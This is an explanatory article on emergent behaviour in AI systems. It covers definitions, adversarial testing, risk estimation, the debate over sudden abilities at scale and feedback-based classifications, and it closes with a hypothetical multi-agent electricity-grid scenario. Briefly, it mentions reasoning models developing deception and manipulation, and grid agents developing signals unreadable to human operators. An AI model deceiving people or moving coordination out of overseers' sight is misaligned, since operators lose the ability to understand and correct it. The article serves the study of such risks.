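# Kinds of emergent behaviour in AI systems and how adversarial testing can be organised around them

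## Emergence, adversarial testing and risk analysis

Emergent behaviour in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is behaviour that nobody designed and that does not appear in the system's parts or in smaller versions of it. It can be harmful, but it can also be useful, as when large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to write computer code and do sums while being trained to predict the next word of a text. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, deliberately searches for inputs or situations that make a system fail or do harm. Risk analysis estimates how much each possible failure matters, so that the people in charge can decide what to guard against first.

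### What emergence means

People who study complex systems call a system's behaviour emergent when it is hard to work out from the system's parts. The price of tomatoes in a town market, for example, results from hundreds of small decisions to buy, wait or walk on to the next stall, and someone who studied a single shopper closely would learn little about next week's price. An explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists market prices among its examples of emergence, along with ant colonies and bureaucracies. Its counterexample is a car, which engineers can more or less explain by going through the parts.

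The idea is broad, perhaps too broad. CSET concedes that it is hard to think of a system without emergence, and a classification scheme in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) counts even a machine's intended function as a simple kind. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) therefore require more than difficulty. On their account, a system shows emergence when a shorter description becomes available that uses a few large-scale quantities and still predicts its behaviour, so the observer can ignore the fine detail. They call this coarse-graining. For example, an economist can forecast a recession, imperfectly, from interest rates and unemployment without following every household. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden or surprising.

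Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something narrower by emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve of the smaller models' scores. They measure size by the computation used in training or by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The standard example is arithmetic. Krakauer and colleagues report that when adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 1% accuracy, one with 13 billion reached 8%, and one with 175 billion reached 80%. The definition caught on, and *Emergence* (2025), a survey running from physics to computer science, counts more than 5,500 citations of Wei and Tay's paper in four years. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)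 notes that critics attribute the sudden jumps to the way researchers score the answers.

"Emergent" is also used loosely to mean little more than that the developers did not expect the behaviour. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found at least four definitions in research on language models, two of which are nearly opposite. One is a property that the model was not explicitly trained to have, and the other is a property that it learned from its training data. They point out that the first can be read broadly enough to include anything the developers were unaware of, even if the model plainly learned it from the data. For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible-looking chess moves, many of them illegal. The web is full of chess transcripts, so this would surprise only someone who did not know what was in the training data. Emergence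 in this sense depends on what the developers know, so a behaviour stops being emergent once they learn of it, even if the model still behaves the same way.

A network called OthelloGPT shows how widely these meanings can differ. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, then found what looked like a representation of the board inside it.

- In the complex-systems sense this is a possible case of emergence, since a compact model of the board would capture the regularities in a great mass of move sequences. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even so: a later study described the internal model as a large bag of heuristics, and the evidence that the network relied on the board to predict moves was weak.
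- By the definition that Wei and colleagues use, nobody has shown that it qualifies, because the claim did not rest on any comparison between smaller and larger versions.
- Whether it was a surprise depends on whom one asks. A reader who expected the network to memorise sequences may be astonished, but somebody had to suspect that there was a board in there before looking for one.

Three-digit addition, by contrast, fits the machine-learning definition of emergence well, but Krakauer and colleagues do not accept a jump in scores as emergence without evidence that the network has reorganised internally.

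These differences matter for testing. Testing parts one at a time will miss a behaviour that arises from their combination. If an ability arrives with scale, a clean result on a smaller model does not carry over to a larger one. If the developers were merely unaware of something in the training data, reading the data might have taken less effort than any test. It is therefore useful to reserve "emergence" for behaviour of a whole system that is not evident from its parts or smaller versions, "emergent ability" for a skill that arrives unpredicted with scale, and "unforeseen" for the rest.

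### How adversarial testing works

Red teaming began in military war games and later spread to computer security. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet.

Suppose a bank wants to test a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can look up their accounts. The testers first choose a target, which could be the language model alone or the model together with the account database, the login page and the filters around it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Microsoft and favour attacks on the whole system. This makes sense because a thief who cannot fool the model will try the login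 page.

Then the testers write down what will count as a failure, for instance that the chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another. If they leave this until after the test, they will have to argue about every odd reply. In computer security, the testers and the organisation being tested also agree on "rules of engagement", which set out what is in scope, what is off limits and how the testers will report what they find. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want AI testers to agree on such rules too.

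The search can be manual or automatic. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, one good reply is weak evidence of how it usually behaves, and testers have to repeat their attempts and vary the conditions. They record what they tried, which version of the system they tested, and how often it failed. They also need to report what they find to the right people. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

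AI differs most from other software in how hard its flaws are to fix. A programmer can often close an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code. After more than a decade of research, nobody has a comparable repair for adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Developers often add a safeguard around the model instead, leaving the model itself unchanged. When testers check a fix, they repeat the attempts that worked before and also search for new ones, because the fix may block only the attempts they reported.

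A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a fixed scoring method, so two models' results are comparable. In an adversarial test, each attempt depends on what the last one produced, and the number of failures found depends on the team's skill and patience as well as on the system. According to *Reality Check* (2025), the advantages of adversarial testing over static benchmarks are that it resembles real use more closely and checks whether existing safeguards work. A single failure proves that the failure is possible, but finding none proves very little. CSET similarly notes that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent.

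Much of what is called AI red teaming falls short of this procedure. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams, which attack ordinary computer systems. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported a stage for agreeing terms beforehand or for systematically analysing vulnerabilities. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that "red teaming" has no settled meaning and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

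### Risk and controls

In its simplest form, the risk of a failure is its likelihood multiplied by its severity:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose the bank's chatbot reveals a stranger's balance once in 100,000 conversations, the bank expects a million conversations a year, and each leak costs £500 in compensation and lost custom. That makes ten leaks and an expected loss of £5,000 a year. A different failure, in which the chatbot sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, might happen once in ten million conversations and cost £50,000. The expected loss is also £5,000 a year, but most years would have no cases.

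Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Their guidance covers extreme risks, where an AI system might damage critical infrastructure or harm a whole society. They suggest first rating the size of an impact by category and then, for the most general-purpose systems, trying to quantify it, for example in expected deaths. Where nobody can measure probability or consequence, they ask organisations at least to document how they looked for the risk and what they did about it.

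A control is a safeguard that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. For example, a filter that checks the chatbot's replies for account numbers makes a leak less likely, and a cap on transfers limits the harm from a mistaken payment. Barrett and colleagues list several controls for advanced systems, including gradual release, off-switches for data centres, and "least privilege", the security principle of giving a system only the access its job requires. Least privilege is especially useful against emergent behaviour because it can work even if nobody foresaw the failure. If the chatbot can open only the logged-in customer's account, it cannot leak another customer's balance from the database, whatever behaviour it develops.

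### Testing without a specification

Testers of ordinary software usually work from a specification, which states what the program must do. If a payroll program must pay £20 an hour for the first 40 hours and £30 an hour after that, a tester can enter 45 hours and treat any result other than £950 as a fault. CSET explains that the developers of a language model specify how it learns from data, but not how it produces its results. They find out what it can do by trying it, and a tester who finds a behaviour that nobody foresaw has no expected result to compare it with.

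Testers can avoid part of this difficulty by specifying outcomes. "No customer sees another customer's balance" is a usable criterion whatever causes the leak. But this covers only harms that somebody has thought of. Talk of emergence can also become an excuse for not trying to specify anything. Rogers and Luccioni object that it encourages the belief that developers cannot, or need not, state in which cases a model is safe to use, which they consider dangerous on engineering grounds alone.

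Sinha and colleagues name emergence as one of three properties that set AI apart from traditional software under test. The others are its domain (developers use AI for jobs that traditional software does badly, such as recognising objects or translating) and its opacity (people often cannot tell why a particular failure occurred). They take no side in the debate over how to define emergence, and rely only on the observation that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict. Common vulnerabilities in other software usually come from an isolated mistake, such as an unchecked input or a wrongly set permission, so a tester can look for familiar types of mistake. But a tester has no obvious place to start looking for failures that appear only in rare or critical situations. Bad training data, for example, may have no visible effect until much later in the process. Sinha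 and colleagues recommend randomised tests, varied conditions and tools for finding rare failures.

Sinha and colleagues wrote a position paper and do not count how many AI failures are emergent in any sense. The difference between AI and traditional software is probably one of degree, since traditional software also has emergent faults. They themselves observe that components which are each secure can be vulnerable in combination. The case for a difference is stronger when emergence and opacity are considered together. When an unexpected interaction breaks a payroll system, a programmer can usually read the source code and trace the cause, which is mostly not possible with a neural network.

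Some specialists conclude that AI flaws need separate reporting centres and testing rules. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it runs through the AI. Emergence supports their argument on this point, since a team that examined only the model would miss failures that arise between the model and the software around it.

Barrett and colleagues had earlier advised developers of the most advanced, general-purpose systems to look for emergent properties through red teaming and adversarial testing, with long and extensive interaction. They listed this as an idea for later versions of the NIST framework because they thought proper guidance needed more research. They suggested that developers consider increasing training computation by no more than three times at each step and testing after each one, to catch a property while it was only partly formed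 and a response was still feasible. A model with at least twice the data or parameters of its predecessor would need especially intensive testing. Testers could also generate test cases automatically, as DeepMind had done when it used one language model to test another.

In the arithmetic example, the larger model has 175 billion parameters, more than thirteen times the 13 billion of the smaller one. A developer who kept each increase below a doubling would have had to train and test at least three models in between, at considerable cost, and might have seen the score for three-digit addition rise gradually. Rogers and Luccioni suspect that testing such intermediate sizes would often reveal a smooth rise where there had appeared to be a leap. If they are wrong, and a dangerous ability can emerge fully within a single step, this schedule gives much less warning. Barrett and colleagues cautioned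 that detecting hazardous capabilities in increasingly advanced systems may prove difficult or even impossible.

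## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Testers get less warning of a new ability if it appears suddenly than if it develops gradually. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether abilities do appear suddenly, and much of the disagreement is about how to score a model's answers.

### What the plots showed

Wei and colleagues gathered scores for five families of language models and plotted them against training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps. On eight sets of problems, models given a few worked examples in the prompt did no better than chance until training computation reached a certain level, and much better beyond it. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a jump that looks sudden may cover a tenfold increase in training computation.

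| Task | Model family | Parameters at onset | Training FLOPs at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions (26 topics) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions (30 topics) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

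On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to law, Chinchilla scored better than random guessing with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same training computation. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do.

People can easily misread a model's failure, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM later succeeded without that change of design, using roughly eight times as much computation.

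Some techniques also work only above a certain model size. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters, so anyone who had tried it on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

However, Wei and colleagues stressed that these thresholds can move. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, a PaLM model with only 62 billion scored above it. They tentatively attributed this to better training data and differences in design. One team found that training on written instructions helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

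### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

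| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the whole-answer score by only 11 points, while going from 0.8 to 0.95, an improvement half as large, raises it by almost 50. The middle column rises steadily throughout.

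To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues start from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token, the loss is −log *p*, which is small when the model gives the right token a high probability. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model has *N* parameters, and *c* > 0 and *α* < 0 are constants, they suppose that

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^*α*

*p*(*N*) = exp(−loss(*N*))

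chance that all *n* tokens are right ≈ *p*(*N*)^*n* = exp(−*n* × loss(*N*))

A longer answer multiplies the loss by a larger *n*, so a model must be bigger before it gets many whole answers right. The formula is smooth, but its curve looks much like the published ones when plotted with a logarithmic horizontal axis.

A short test makes the effect worse. A model with *p* = 0.5 gets about one whole answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. The flat part of the curve may therefore hide a low but nonzero success rate.

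The calculation assumes that success on each token is independent of success on the others, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote is false. When a model adds numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% of the tokens right on the other half. Its average token accuracy is 90%, so the formula predicts that 35% of its answers will be entirely correct, but the actual figure would be about 55%. When errors cluster in this way, more answers are entirely correct than the formula predicts, and the curve is usually less steep. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, although the general argument still holds.

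Schaeffer and colleagues then tested their explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers the same and changed only the scoring, from whether the whole answer was right to token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. Under the new scoring, performance improved fairly steadily as models grew, instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smaller models got some whole answers right.

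Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One rule gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With so many tasks, about 40 scoring rules and ten model families, a few curves might jump by chance. They also created a jump in small image-reconstruction networks by counting only the images whose error fell below a cutoff. This shows that scoring can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced all the reported jumps, and they say explicitly that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

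### What the scoring argument leaves standing

Koyejo told Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that his team had looked at how well a model predicts each digit in turn. The article illustrates the case for partial credit with 100 plus 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Wei replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) add in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000.

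Both sides have a point, because they want the score for different purposes. Partial credit helps a developer forecast how the next model will perform, but a bank customer has no use for a transfer with only nine of the account number's ten digits right. An attacker also needs the whole answer, but may be able to try repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give a better than 60% chance of at least one success. A rate that looks like zero on a test may therefore be high enough to do harm.

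Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer's team plotted its larger test on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. This is a fair objection about the size of the gain, but it doesn't change the finding that small models scored above zero. Their more serious objection to the scoring argument is that Wei and colleagues had found sharp rises even with partial credit on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

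The best evidence that some abilities have a real threshold comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The team trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. The main comparison followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in each language), all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

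Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with smoother scores. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers. They still did no better than 0.75, the score for giving each option in a four-option question a probability of one quarter. This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, although on different tasks.

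Du and colleagues found that scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below 2.2, then rose gradually. Even a gradual rise can't be forecast by extending the earlier scores, because they are flat and don't show where it will start.

They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This also explains the earlier thresholds in size. With the amount of training data fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* as

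loss(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*a*

where *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and *N*₀ and *a* are positive constants. If an ability needs a loss below *η*, it needs at least *N*₀ × (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*a*) parameters. More or better data could bring a smaller model to the same loss, and Du and colleagues note that LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU with less computation.

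A small experiment in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Larger models learned to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt after fewer training examples, but models of every size learned it at about the same loss. However, a loss of 2.2 can't serve as a universal warning threshold. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so the figure may not be comparable across developers. Berti and colleagues also cite a case in which two models had matching loss but very different abilities, because the text relevant to those abilities differed from what the models had trained on.

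### Chance and prediction

Most scaling curves rest on one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the runs with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might therefore have found a sudden jump or a nearly linear improvement, depending on the seeds.

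Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also found a real minimum size. Models with only one layer never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, while some with three layers did. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, then trained each model 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above chance. The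 larger model's runs consistently reached that level at 10%. This is weaker evidence than full retraining, and much of it concerns learning a format, but it suggests that a small change in data can determine whether an ability appears.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear within a single training run. The study used versions of Pythia models saved during training, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. All ten models learned it at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In the runs where a model learned the task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply.

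To find out why performance jumped, the researchers examined attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. The jump coincided with the appearance of useful attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token or copying from an earlier place. Transplanting up to 16 of these patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the later performance. This is good evidence that the patterns caused the jump, though only for simple tasks in very small models, and it does not let a developer predict when a pattern will form.

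Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that seems to contradict all this. It covered two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The curves were continuous but often wavy, and some declined among the largest models. However, if each model family has its threshold at a different size, pooling thousands of models could hide them all. Zhao's average over seeds was smoother than many of the individual curves for the same reason. The study is good evidence against a universal threshold in parameter count, but much weaker evidence that the next model in a given family will improve gradually.

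Two methods can forecast these abilities to some extent. One of them, *PassUntil*, from *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), keeps asking a model the same question until it has succeeded once or twice, and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. It can detect rates that an ordinary test would record as zero, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate. It does not suit multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options will soon succeed by chance.

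Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, give weak models extra training on the task itself, which makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of extra training, they fit a curve that predicts when the ability will appear without extra training. On four benchmarks where large models had already shown the jump, in some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the computation would have the ability. That range would cover one of the threefold steps that Barrett and colleagues recommended, but probably not two. The method also requires someone to have named the ability in advance and collected examples of it.

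### Reasoning models and when to test again

So far "larger" has mostly meant more parameters or more training on text. Berti and colleagues extend the idea of emergence to large reasoning models, which can search through possible solutions before replying. Developers train these models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful answers, so a model may gain an ability while its number of parameters stays the same. The survey describes a shift during such training from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy, and lists deception and manipulation among the harmful behaviours that can develop. Calling all of this emergent stretches Wei's definition. Developers were also rewarding better reasoning, so they would have expected it to improve, even if they did not foresee the strategies that produced the improvement.

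A smooth curve is most useful to a tester when it measures the steps of a task. Suppose a fraud against the bank requires ten successful steps, and a new model raises the success rate per step from 80% to 95%. By the earlier calculation, the chance of completing the fraud rises from about 11% to 60%. A team that had recorded only completed frauds would see a sudden jump, which it could have estimated beforehand if it had recorded each step. The estimate fails if one step depends on a skill the model does not yet have, because progress on the other nine does not show when the model will gain it. A smooth curve of overall loss is even less useful, because it averages over a vast number of tokens, few of which relate to fraud.

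A larger model needs new tests, and so does a model of the same size after longer training or a change of data, because either can take it past a threshold. Even repeating the same training with a new seed might produce an ability that the first run lacked, so a developer should test the model it will release and not rely on results from another run. Testers should also retry attacks that failed on earlier models. Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models, and an attack that failed on the last model because that model was too small could work on the next.

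A model also needs retesting after any further stage of training, such as training on instructions or by reinforcement learning. In the leaderboard study, models with such training differed significantly from those without it, although the kind of training made no significant difference. Compressing a finished model to make it cheaper to run is another reason to retest. Berti and colleagues report that performance can collapse beyond a certain degree of compression, and the developer needs to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests and has kept its other skills.

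Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. A developer could run a short set of tests at regular points in training, chosen by loss and computation as well as model size, and start the full set when scores on individual steps of a task begin to change. For the most dangerous abilities, it would also make sense to use Snell's method and give a copy of the model extra training on the task under secure conditions. If a little extra training produces the ability, the next model may well have it without that training.

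## The main ways of classifying emergent behaviour

A developer who knows when to retest a model still has to decide what to look for. Sorting emergent behaviour into kinds can help, but researchers do this in quite different ways. Some look at feedback, meaning how a system's overall behaviour changes what its parts do next. Another way is to list particular behaviours, such as learning from the prompt. Security specialists mostly sort attacks, starting from what an attacker does.

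### What makes a classification useful

For a tester, a good classification has four properties:

- Its categories do not overlap, so nobody counts one failure twice.
- Together they cover the field, so every failure has a place.
- Different people put the same case in the same category.
- Cases in different categories need different tests or different controls.

The last property matters most, because a classification can have the other three and still be useless. If the bank sorted its chatbot's failures by day of the week, the categories would not overlap, every failure would fit into one, and nobody would argue about which. But a leak on Tuesday would need the same repair as a leak on Thursday.

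### Sorting by feedback

Philosophers have long divided emergence by how hard it is to explain. David Chalmers called emergent behaviour weak if it is merely unexpected given the rules the parts follow, and strong if nobody could deduce it from those rules even in principle. Mark Bedau added a nominal kind, which covers any property a whole can have and its parts cannot. In *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005), Fromm kept these three, added a "multiple" kind between weak and strong, and classified all four by the feedback involved.

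| Type | Feedback | Example | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia: simple, intentional | None; the design fixes each part's role | A clock | Predictable |
| Ib: simple, unintentional | Only between neighbouring parts | An avalanche | Predictable |
| IIa: weak, stable | From the whole to its parts, negative | Ants looking for food | In principle, though not in every detail |
| IIb: weak, unstable | From the whole to its parts, positive | A fad | In principle, though not in every detail |
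| IIIa: multiple, forming patterns | Positive at short range, negative at long range | A zebra's stripes | Chaotic or unpredictable |
| IIIb: multiple, adaptive | Many loops, and a barrier that suddenly gives way | A scientific revolution | Chaotic or unpredictable |
| IV: strong | All of these, and feedback between systems | The origin of life | Unpredictable even in principle |

Type IIa emergence involves negative feedback, which opposes a change. For example, when tomatoes become expensive, shoppers buy fewer and the price comes down again. Type IIb involves positive feedback, which reinforces a change, as in a fad, where people buy a product mainly because others are buying it.

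Bedau holds that one can derive weakly emergent behaviour from the rules that the parts follow, but only by simulating the system. Testers looking for type II behaviour therefore have to run the whole system for long enough that the feedback can take effect. They also need to watch more than the messages between the parts. Fromm distinguishes direct interaction, as when birds in a flock react to one another, from indirect interaction, as when an ant leaves a scent trail that other ants follow later. AI agents that edit a shared file could likewise influence one another without exchanging messages.

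Fromm treats positive feedback as unstable, which is not always true. Suppose good news raises the price of electricity by 1%, and traders respond to each rise by buying enough to cause another one, *g* times as large. The rises add up to

1% × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …)

If *g* is 0.5, the total settles at 2%. If *g* is 1.1, every rise is larger than the one before, and after ten further rounds they add up to about 18.5%. The price keeps rising without limit only if *g* is at least 1, so a tester who finds a reinforcing loop still has to measure how strong it is. Negative feedback does not always stabilise a system, since, as Fromm notes, a system can behave chaotically when its feedback arrives late.

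The types also overlap more than the table shows. Fromm lists bubbles and crashes in financial markets under type IIb, but puts real stock markets in type IIIa, because imitation drives prices up only until careful investors decide that the shares cost too much. Someone who watched the market for a week, rather than ten years, might see only the reinforcing loop. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, also spans several types. Its moving patterns are type IIIa, but a working computer built from them is Fromm's toy model of type IV, even though he classes the function of ordinary software as type Ia. According to *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), researchers have not agreed on how to define the types, and many real systems contain several of them at once.

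Type IV is the hardest to define. Fromm supports it partly by comparing two numbers. One physicist estimates that all the matter in the universe could have processed about 10¹²⁰ bits of information since the universe began. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 92 has about as many possible sequences (20⁹²). Fromm concludes that the laws of atomic physics cannot in practice determine how living things behave. But a large count is not enough to make something type IV. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than 10¹²⁰ possible replies of only 26 tokens, and few people would put a one-sentence reply in the same category as the origin of life.

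### Feedback among AI agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025), by Paul Darius, Thomas Hoppe and Andrei Aleksandrov of the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, applies Fromm's types to groups of AI agents. An agent here is a program that acts with some independence, for example by trading electricity. The study concerns systemic risks, meaning events that could cripple a large system or seriously damage society.

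Darius and colleagues exclude type I because it covers machines whose parts behave in fixed, testable ways or passive things such as water molecules. They also exclude type IV because they know of no group of AI agents that produces it. They treat type III as a combination of type II loops. They single out the unstable kind of type II, IIb, as a likely source of systemic risk, because a loop that only reinforces itself has nothing to stop it and usually ends badly.

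To find such loops, they devised a diagram language called Agentology. A structure diagram shows the agents in a system and how they interact, and marks each as deterministic, probabilistic or human. A process diagram shows the steps in order, with dashed arrows wherever a later step changes an earlier one. For example, language models are trained on text from the web, some of which earlier models wrote. If people correct the errors before the next model trains on the text, the loop is type IIa and the quality of the web holds up. If a crawler collects everything unchecked, the loop is type IIb, and both the web and the models may get worse with each round. The diagrams for these two cases differ mainly in the human check. This is a good argument for sorting by feedback, because identifying a reinforcing loop suggests adding something that opposes it as a control.

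However, Agentology has no rules for calculating what a diagram implies. It can show that a loop exists, but not whether *g* is 0.5 or 1.1.

Concentrating on unstable loops is also risky, because a stable outcome can be harmful. Darius and colleagues class tacit collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices high without any agreement, as type IIb. The rise in prices reinforces itself but can end in an equilibrium where every seller charges too much and none has a reason to stop, so a tester who looked only for runaway prices would miss it.

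People do not always apply Fromm's scheme in the same way. Fromm puts chain reactions in type Ib because each particle sets off its neighbour, but Darius and colleagues give a nuclear chain reaction as an example of type IIb. They say that stable type IIa usually combines positive and negative feedback, a combination that marks type IIIa in Fromm's table. They also introduce online echo chambers as a partial example of type IIIa, then say that the part they have described is really IIb. These three researchers had studied the scheme closely and still disagreed with its author, so a busy test team would probably apply it no more consistently.

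From the feedback types, a review of earlier research and two scenarios, the study derives 17 risks in seven groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Communication | Too little communication; oversensitivity to changes in others' behaviour; communication that nobody controls |
| Start-up | Early errors that spread |
| Long-run behaviour | Declining quality; agents that depend too closely on one another; herding; individually sensible adaptation that makes a bad pattern worse |
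| Exit | Distrust that makes agents leave |
| Coalitions | Echo chambers; a minority that controls the rest; tacit collusion |
| Resources | Misuse of shared resources; discriminatory allocation |
| Growing complexity | Unpredictable evolution; unsafe combinations of safe agents; chaotic switching between harmful patterns |

These groups do not follow Fromm's types. Herding and tacit collusion are both type IIb, for instance, but the table lists herding under long-run behaviour and tacit collusion under coalitions. Some groups are defined by when a problem appears and others by what it involves, so an early error in sharing out resources would fit two of them. The table is still useful as a checklist because it includes problems a tester might not think of, such as agents that communicate too little.

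### Two constructed scenarios

The first scenario is a future electricity grid in which AI agents run household appliances, pool the output of many homes and trade power. A favourable weather forecast prompts several trading agents to buy. The price rises slightly, other agents follow the trend, and news of the rise attracts still more buyers, until the price has little to do with the cost of generating electricity. Tacit collusion starts when one company's agent raises its price a little and a competitor's agent finds that it earns more by matching the rise than by undercutting it.

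Both patterns involve similar agents. Darius and colleagues then add contrarian agents, which sell when prices look too high, and manipulative ones, which fake the start of a trend and profit when others follow. The market now has both reinforcing and opposing feedback loops, which makes it type III, and bubbles of various sizes form and burst unpredictably. In the most serious version, the agents that balance the grid also develop their own signals, which are efficient but unreadable to human operators. When a fault or an attacker disrupts the signals, coordination breaks down, the operators cannot find the cause, and the failure spreads into a blackout.

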